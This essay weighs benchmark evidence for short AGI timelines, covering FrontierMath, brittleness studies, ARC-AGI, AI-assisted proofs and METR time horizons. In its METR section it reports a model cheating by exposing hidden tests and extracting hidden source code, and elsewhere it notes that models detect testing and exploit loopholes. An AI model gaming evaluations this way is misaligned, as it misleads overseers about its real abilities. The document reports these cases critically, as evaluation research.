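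One reason to distrust this rise is that OpenAI paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems, and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement. In the discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said there was a verbal agreement not to use the material in training, and a commenter urged them to get it in writing. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI also has 28 of the 48 private problems in that tier, with their solutions, and Epoch AI holds back the other 20.

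Two pieces of evidence suggest that this access doesn't explain the high scores. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, its models should do best on the problems it could see. But in Epoch AI's tests, GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 problems held back and only 3 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. Those numbers are very small, and they concern a 2025 model. Claude Fable 5 is a better test because Anthropic has no access to the solutions. It scored 90.2% on Tier 4, above the 83.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

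The other reason for distrust is the quality of the questions. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked them by hand. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of problems had errors. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

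A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because it marks correct answers as wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the institute found a faulty grader had denied five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 credit for one problem. Because the problem set was later corrected, the 5% and the 97.6% come from different sets of problems, and the correction could explain part of the rise, but only a small part. Even if no model could have got credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, the launch score of 5% on 50 problems would be about 8% on the 31 sound ones, which still leaves a rise of around 90 points. Models were also improving before the correction. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that AI had by then solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once.

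### What a saturated test shows

A score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. It shows that AI can find the answers to research-level questions when an expert already knows the answer and a program can check it. The grader checks only the final answer, so the score doesn't show that the model can prove it. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved three of its problems between them, partly by relying on correct assumptions that they hadn't justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's method was quite close to his own.

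Tier 4 also doesn't measure how AI does on problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 such problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose these for their significance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to 5, at a cost of more than $220,000.

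So the same model scored about 98% on one hard mathematics test and 3% on another. The gap probably overstates the difference in difficulty between known and open problems, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. An 18-page proof of an earlier Erdős result took 1.2 million lines of Lean. But the new test has an advantage over the breakthroughs that companies announce, because it gives every model the same problems and budget and counts the failures. Adamczewski and Bloom say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that those breakthroughs fall short of a systematic study.

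OpenAI made the largest such announcement in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an OpenAI model tried 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372. The company claims full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the problems the model tried. Only 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions state the original problems correctly. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

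Even if many more of the proofs fail, this is hard to explain if models only do well on problems whose answers they have seen. It also shows that a saturated test is a poor measure of ability on the problems that remain, since two models could both score close to 100% on Tier 4 and differ several-fold in how many open problems they can solve.

### Broad names for narrow tests

SWE-bench is named after software engineering, but it consists of changes to 12 Python projects, each with a written description of what is wrong. It leaves out deciding what to build, talking to users and maintaining a system for years. METR's small 2025 trial also suggested that a human reviewer wouldn't necessarily accept code that passes the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint when people were impressed by AI's results on professional exams: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions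 all day."

In a 2025 systematic review of construct validity, Andrew Bean and 28 other experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring problems in how researchers define the ability they want to measure, choose tasks for it and score the results. Only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. Most of these benchmarks are not used in AGI forecasts, so the review is better evidence about benchmarking practice in general than about any particular forecast.

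A model's ranking on standard tests may not carry over to ordinary work. Roig ran 35 model configurations through simple office tasks, such as searching files and querying a database, and changed the values each time so that models couldn't rely on memorised answers. Standard rankings predicted the results poorly, and newer families such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 didn't always beat their predecessors. However, Roig works for a company that sells AI to businesses, and the study left out the strongest models of its time. Differences between models of similar ability are also harder to predict than differences between weak and strong ones.

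An AI system that does well on hard tasks may still fail at easy ones, so we can't infer easy skills from hard ones as we often can with people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long task. It also reports a newer source of the evaluation gap, the mismatch between how a system performs in tests and in use. Models have more often been able to tell when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the test. Exploiting loopholes gives a model a higher score than it deserves, but Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about the opposite error, in which safety tests miss a dangerous ability before release.

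### Why do flawed benchmarks agree with each other?

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that the flaws differ from test to test. SWE-bench Verified leaked into training data and FrontierMath had wrong answer keys, and there is no reason such different flaws should favour the same models. Yet the models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

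Ho and colleagues tested how far a single number per model could go in predicting scores. In their formula, the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one far above or below it should score close to 100% or 0%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

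The single number accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. It also tracks METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) better than most individual benchmarks do (median 0.62). Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index.

Scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because the comparisons include both old and new models. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

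Among models of the same generation, the ranking depends more on the skill. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra held the record on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large common factor and a much smaller second one that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second factor are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and perhaps mathematics. The *ADELE technical blog* cites other studies that found one factor or three, and attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and benchmarks. A timeline based on a single score could mislead, because the score could keep rising through gains in mathematics while a skill that AI research needs lags behind.

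A deeper objection is that the common factor may include a flaw shared by all the benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes Epoch AI's index as capturing a propensity to get high scores, which is related to capability but not the same thing. The preference for tidy problems that Naam complains of could be such a flaw, since all the large developers can train for tasks that are easy to mark. If such training inflates every score, the inflation becomes part of the common factor, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't reveal it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

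The agreement between benchmarks is good evidence that scores aren't mostly the product of leaks and grading errors in individual benchmarks. But the benchmarks could still share a bias, and to rule that out, a forecaster needs results from tasks that nobody designed as a test. Open mathematics problems partly qualify, and AI has now solved some of them, but they are unusually clear-cut because a proof is either right or wrong.

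## Do models fail when problems differ from their training data?

Even a benchmark with no leaks or grading errors may consist of problems much like those a model was trained on. If Marcus is right, scores will drop once the problems stop looking familiar. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the cases it is later given. A model is brittle if it loses a lot of performance after a shift that wouldn't matter to someone who understood the task. Brittleness is better evidence for Marcus's argument than a drop on harder problems, because people also score lower when problems get harder.

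In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), Marcus compared a language model to a times table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't give the answer to 13 × 14. He admitted that the comparison was loose, because models do generalise to some extent. But they were much better at multiplying four-digit numbers than six-digit ones, although anyone who has learned long multiplication can use the same method for both.

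### One sum, three versions

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. If he picks 37 on Friday and 52 on Saturday instead, the same method gives 37 + 52 + 74 = 163. Adding to the original problem that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average doesn't change the answer of 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. But OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185.

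The version with the small kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Apple. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. A model that understood the arithmetic should score about the same on all of them.

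Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The score of Google's small Gemma 2 model fell from 87% to about 79%, while GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, stayed at about 95%. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered scores far more, by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview and about 65 for the worst-affected model.

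Contamination could account for some of the loss on new numbers, but it doesn't explain why an extra sentence lowers scores so much more. A likelier cause is that nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so the models had learned to use them all. Children learn this too. In a French experiment, researchers told pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and many pupils added the two numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people on their questions, so we can't tell how much human scores would also drop.

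Two tests from 2025 used harder mathematics. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the constants and variable names in problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students. o1-preview scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points less on the altered ones, a drop of almost half. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) altered 279 competition problems so that the original method no longer worked, and o1-mini lost about 16 points. The Putnam result is better evidence of brittleness, because needing a new method made the *MATH-Perturb* problems harder.

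Agents have shown a similar weakness. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one of these papers, web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history of interaction, even though the information they needed was still available.

These results show that brittleness was common and often severe in models from 2024 and 2025, but none of the three mathematics tests covers the models of late 2026. Marcus's case against short timelines depends on the weakness persisting as models improve. *GSM-Symbolic* hints that it doesn't, since changing the numbers in the problems hardly affected GPT-4o's accuracy.

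### The Tower of Hanoi and the output limit

In June 2025, another group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. These models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Each puzzle can be made longer without changing its rules, so a failure on a longer version should show where a model stops following a method it can use on a shorter one.

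The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In another puzzle, the player ferries pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two involve swapping checkers along a line and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

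"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi at increasing sizes. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest versions, while reasoning helped on those of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, even though they were well short of their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Gary Marcus welcomed the paper as support for his argument, which he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data.

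The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude. He later described it as a joke that contained errors, but two of its objections are sound. The first is that the models scored zero on some river puzzles that have no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people.

The second objection is that the longest answers didn't fit within the models' output limit. To move n discs, a player must move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. The minimum number of moves M therefore satisfies

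M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, 15 take 32,767 and 20 take more than a million. Models read and write in word fragments called tokens, and the limit in these tests was about 64,000. If writing down a move takes about ten tokens, a solution for ten discs needs around 10,000 tokens and one for 15 discs needs more than 300,000. A model that understood the puzzle perfectly would still score zero on 15 discs. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one.

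But by the same calculation, the limit can't explain the whole collapse. Scores began to fall at around eight discs, which take 255 moves and only about 2,500 tokens. The unsolvable river puzzles don't explain everything either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which can be solved in 11 moves. It usually went wrong within about five moves, though it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen far fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. Neither of Lawsen's objections explains this contrast between the two puzzles, which is better evidence for Marcus's argument than the collapse is.

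The collapse could simply come from small errors adding up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 36% chance of making 1,023 moves without an error (0.999^1023). At 99% per move the chance is about 0.003%, which looks like a total failure to reason. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) showed that catching the errors is enough. Meyerson's team gave a small, cheap model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each. The system made all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc puzzle without an error. A sceptic can fairly reply that people supplied the strategy and the voting scheme.

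### ARC-AGI, a test built for novelty

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system copes with problems it hasn't practised. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. A simple rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get the output exactly right. Every task has its own rule, and most people can work the rules out without special knowledge.

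A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original test in December 2024, after training on some of the public tasks. Chollet's organisation, now called the ARC Prize Foundation, then released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. In May 2025 the released version of o3 had the best score, 3.0%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 95.0%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, drops the examples. An agent plays something like a small video game without instructions, and has to learn by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score at release was 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that by September, Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

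The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, so the harness can't explain the rise to 62.7%. It does explain the other 37 points, since the two scores come from the same model on the same day. Whether those points should count depends on what is being forecast. Someone who wants to know if neural networks generalise on their own should leave them out. A company that wants an automated researcher will use whatever harness works, so a forecast of when it will have that researcher should include them, provided the harness's features also help on tasks other than these games.

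Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. Companies can generate any number of grid puzzles and small games with checkable answers, and they don't disclose how many they use. Results on successive versions of ARC-AGI suggest that practice matters a lot. o3 did well on the original but very poorly on ARC-AGI-2, and the leading models fell back to near zero on the third version. If models had learned to handle new problems in general, a change of format shouldn't have lowered their scores so much.

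That is what Marcus would predict, but his view doesn't easily explain how quickly scores recovered. Models took about five years to reach o3's preview score on the original test. Scores then rose from 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2 in 16 months, and from under 1% to above 60% on ARC-AGI-3 in about six. Even if every gain came from practice, developers now need much less time to make an unfamiliar kind of problem familiar. That may be enough for a short timeline, as long as they can do the same for the tasks involved in AI research. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

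### Problems nobody had solved

Solutions to open mathematical problems are the strongest evidence against the view that models only do well near their training data. If a problem really was open, the model can't have memorised the answer.

In October 2025, OpenAI researchers mistakenly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom had missed when he listed the problems as open. This literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

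In May 2026, however, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

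Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's mass release in October included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, at an average of about three hours of computing per question. Mathematicians were still assessing these results in November, according to Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function

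ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex values of s where the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. The function is zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all of these other zeros have real part 1/2, which would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

AI had been getting closer for some months. Someone at Anthropic had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result on a related question, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged in August that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

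In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis is that every zero lies on Riemann's line. Mathematicians had long known that every zero lies less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had by then shown that the distance is at most 3/8, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

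Alpöge explained his approach in a four-page statement, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar claim about a simpler system that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof uses a tool from calculus that doesn't work for the whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the series had to be. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me", and he warns that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

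### How far mathematicians have checked the proof

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel independently in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Lean checks proofs by strict rules rather than the statistical methods of a language model, so using it is different from having one AI judge another's work.

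Lean doesn't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. The safeguard is to use the maintainer-approved version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities jointly certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it. They ran several checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

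Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of further tests. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check rules out a hidden extra assumption. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the completed checks had found no errors. A few were still running on 22 November, including a full replay of the exported proof by Lean's official kernel.

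The certified files also prove the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for every wider family to which mathematicians have extended the conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing doesn't imply doubt, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

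The certification doesn't cover the other announcements of that autumn. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on a stronger version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The paper depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

Mathematicians have a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis but don't yet understand it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify it, says "we just don't know what the proof is", Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the proof's release "garbled", and Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI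 Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

Until people understand the proof, they can't say how far it goes beyond existing mathematics. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA said that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between existing fields. The October proof of the weaker statement turned out to contain many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says it uses things people had toyed with but hadn't managed to put together. His first impression is that the November proof has "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell whether it builds new theory.

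Even a proof that only combines known techniques would seriously challenge the view that models can't get far from their training data. Most human proofs also combine known techniques, and generations of mathematicians had the same ones and didn't find this combination. Such a proof wouldn't settle whether models can invent new concepts, but most accounts of AGI don't require that.

### Marcus's reply

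Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but says it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. He stresses that a brilliant mathematician guided the work for months, and he believes current AI could not have done it alone. He also finds the result inelegant and of doubtful use, noting that it runs to 250,000 pages.

Claude failed when Anthropic simply asked it for a proof, which is some evidence that he is right about the guidance, although that was an earlier attempt. But his point doesn't apply to OpenAI's October results, because its model tried about 4,000 problems, far too many for anyone to guide each attempt for months. Also, Alpöge mostly chose the direction, if his account is accurate. An AI that needs an expert to choose the direction can't replace the expert, but it could still speed up research a great deal.

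The complaint about length is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones anyway. Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio between the two lengths the de Bruijn factor and suggests that it is probably very large in some fields.

Marcus gave a better answer in May, before the proof existed. He argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the techniques behind recent models probably work best in areas like coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies, and may reach their limits on less formal problems. He counts formal verification as symbolic AI, so he can also claim the proof as a success for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, describes reliable symbolic reasoning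 as a persistent difficulty for large models. Lean makes up for this by checking proofs outside the model.

A checker helps so much because it makes a model useful even when most of its attempts fail. Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a proof are correct. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%, and Lean will identify any that are. Without a checker, there would be about five correct proofs among 495 wrong ones and no dependable way to tell them apart, so the same model would seem far less capable.

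The achievement is still real. Lean rejects bad steps but doesn't supply good ones, and repeated attempts only help if each has some chance of success. More than half of OpenAI's October results also came without a complete Lean proof, although that makes them less certain.

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the Riemann proof to flying to the top of Everest by helicopter, which has nothing to do with mountaineering. That may be a good reason for mathematicians to want a different kind of proof, but a forecaster mainly needs to know which other problems AI can solve.

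Marcus and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, both attribute much of models' success to checkable answers, but they disagree about how much important work has such answers. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

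A program can check some parts of a wedding plan, as it can with a travel itinerary. On TravelPlanner, a test that asks for itineraries within a budget and other constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues report that reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and that adding formal verifiers and critics raised it to about 65%. A program can check whether a trip stays within its budget, but not whether the travellers will enjoy it. AI research is also only partly checkable. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, though each measurement may take a lot of expensive computing, but no program can yet confirm that the method was worth trying.

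## What does METR's time-horizon graph measure, and how reliable are the systems on it?

To forecast when AI could take over research, it helps to know how large a task an agent can finish without help, which a score on contest mathematics doesn't show. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure this. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with a graph that plots each model's horizon against its release date. *AI 2027* made it the main input to its forecast, and critics have attacked it ever since.

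### From tasks to a horizon

In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can under the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length. The model attempts each task about six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

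The next step is to fit a curve to the results. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a model succeeds on a task of length t:

p(t) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. METR chooses h and β separately for each model to match its passes and fails as closely as possible. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

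t = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has an h of 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts that the model will succeed on 96% of four-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI can work on its own, and agents usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts new values, reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

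### The latest values

These are some of the 50% horizons that METR published in January with the enlarged suite:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

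In March METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the values in the last rows of the table are somewhat too high. The value for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By mid-August it had added no other models.

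It did test one more. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol packed its intermediate submissions with code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

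- If they count as failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR leaves them out, it is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours.

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

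The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging how useful Sol is, because an employer has no use for a result obtained by cheating. But a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate Sol's ability. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

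### Software tasks, and tidy ones

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the design of the measure in 2025. In May 2026, when the Mythos result caused alarm online, Marcus assumed for the sake of argument that METR had made the graph carefully, but objected to what people were reading into it. The tasks are software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours.

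METR agrees that time horizons vary by type of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, writes in a METR note on its limits (2026) that horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting what is on screen. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

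A time horizon measured on software tasks can't by itself support a forecast that AI will replace most workers. It is more relevant to forecasts that AI will automate AI research first, because much of that research is software work.

But real software work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear goal that a program can check. METR's original paper listed 16 features that make work messy, such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time. Its longer tasks had 3.2 of these features on average, and none had more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict.

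METR argues that agents were improving at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier tasks, so the trend could hold for real work even if the measured time horizons are too high. This is reasonable evidence about moderately messy tasks, but we can't infer much from it about work as messy as writing a research paper, because the suite contains no tasks that messy.

METR also acknowledges that automatic grading may lead it to overestimate real-world performance, because developers train extensively on tasks that a program can grade. To avoid this, METR would need to design tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies build for training, which it says is hard.

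Leaks of METR's own tasks are probably a smaller problem. About 85% of the tasks are private, and most models score about the same without the public ones. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of tasks can have a large effect on the result, and nearly all of this difference comes from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those research tasks.

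Human times also depend on how well the person knows the project. METR gave its contractors a small set of problems from its own code, and the contractors took much longer than the programmers who maintained that code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that takes a new hire two hours. An experienced employee might need much less time, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of that employee's work.

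### Few long tasks and rough human times

The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for 5 of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Marcus adds that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects that last months or years, so a suite of one-day tasks leaves out much of the difficulty.

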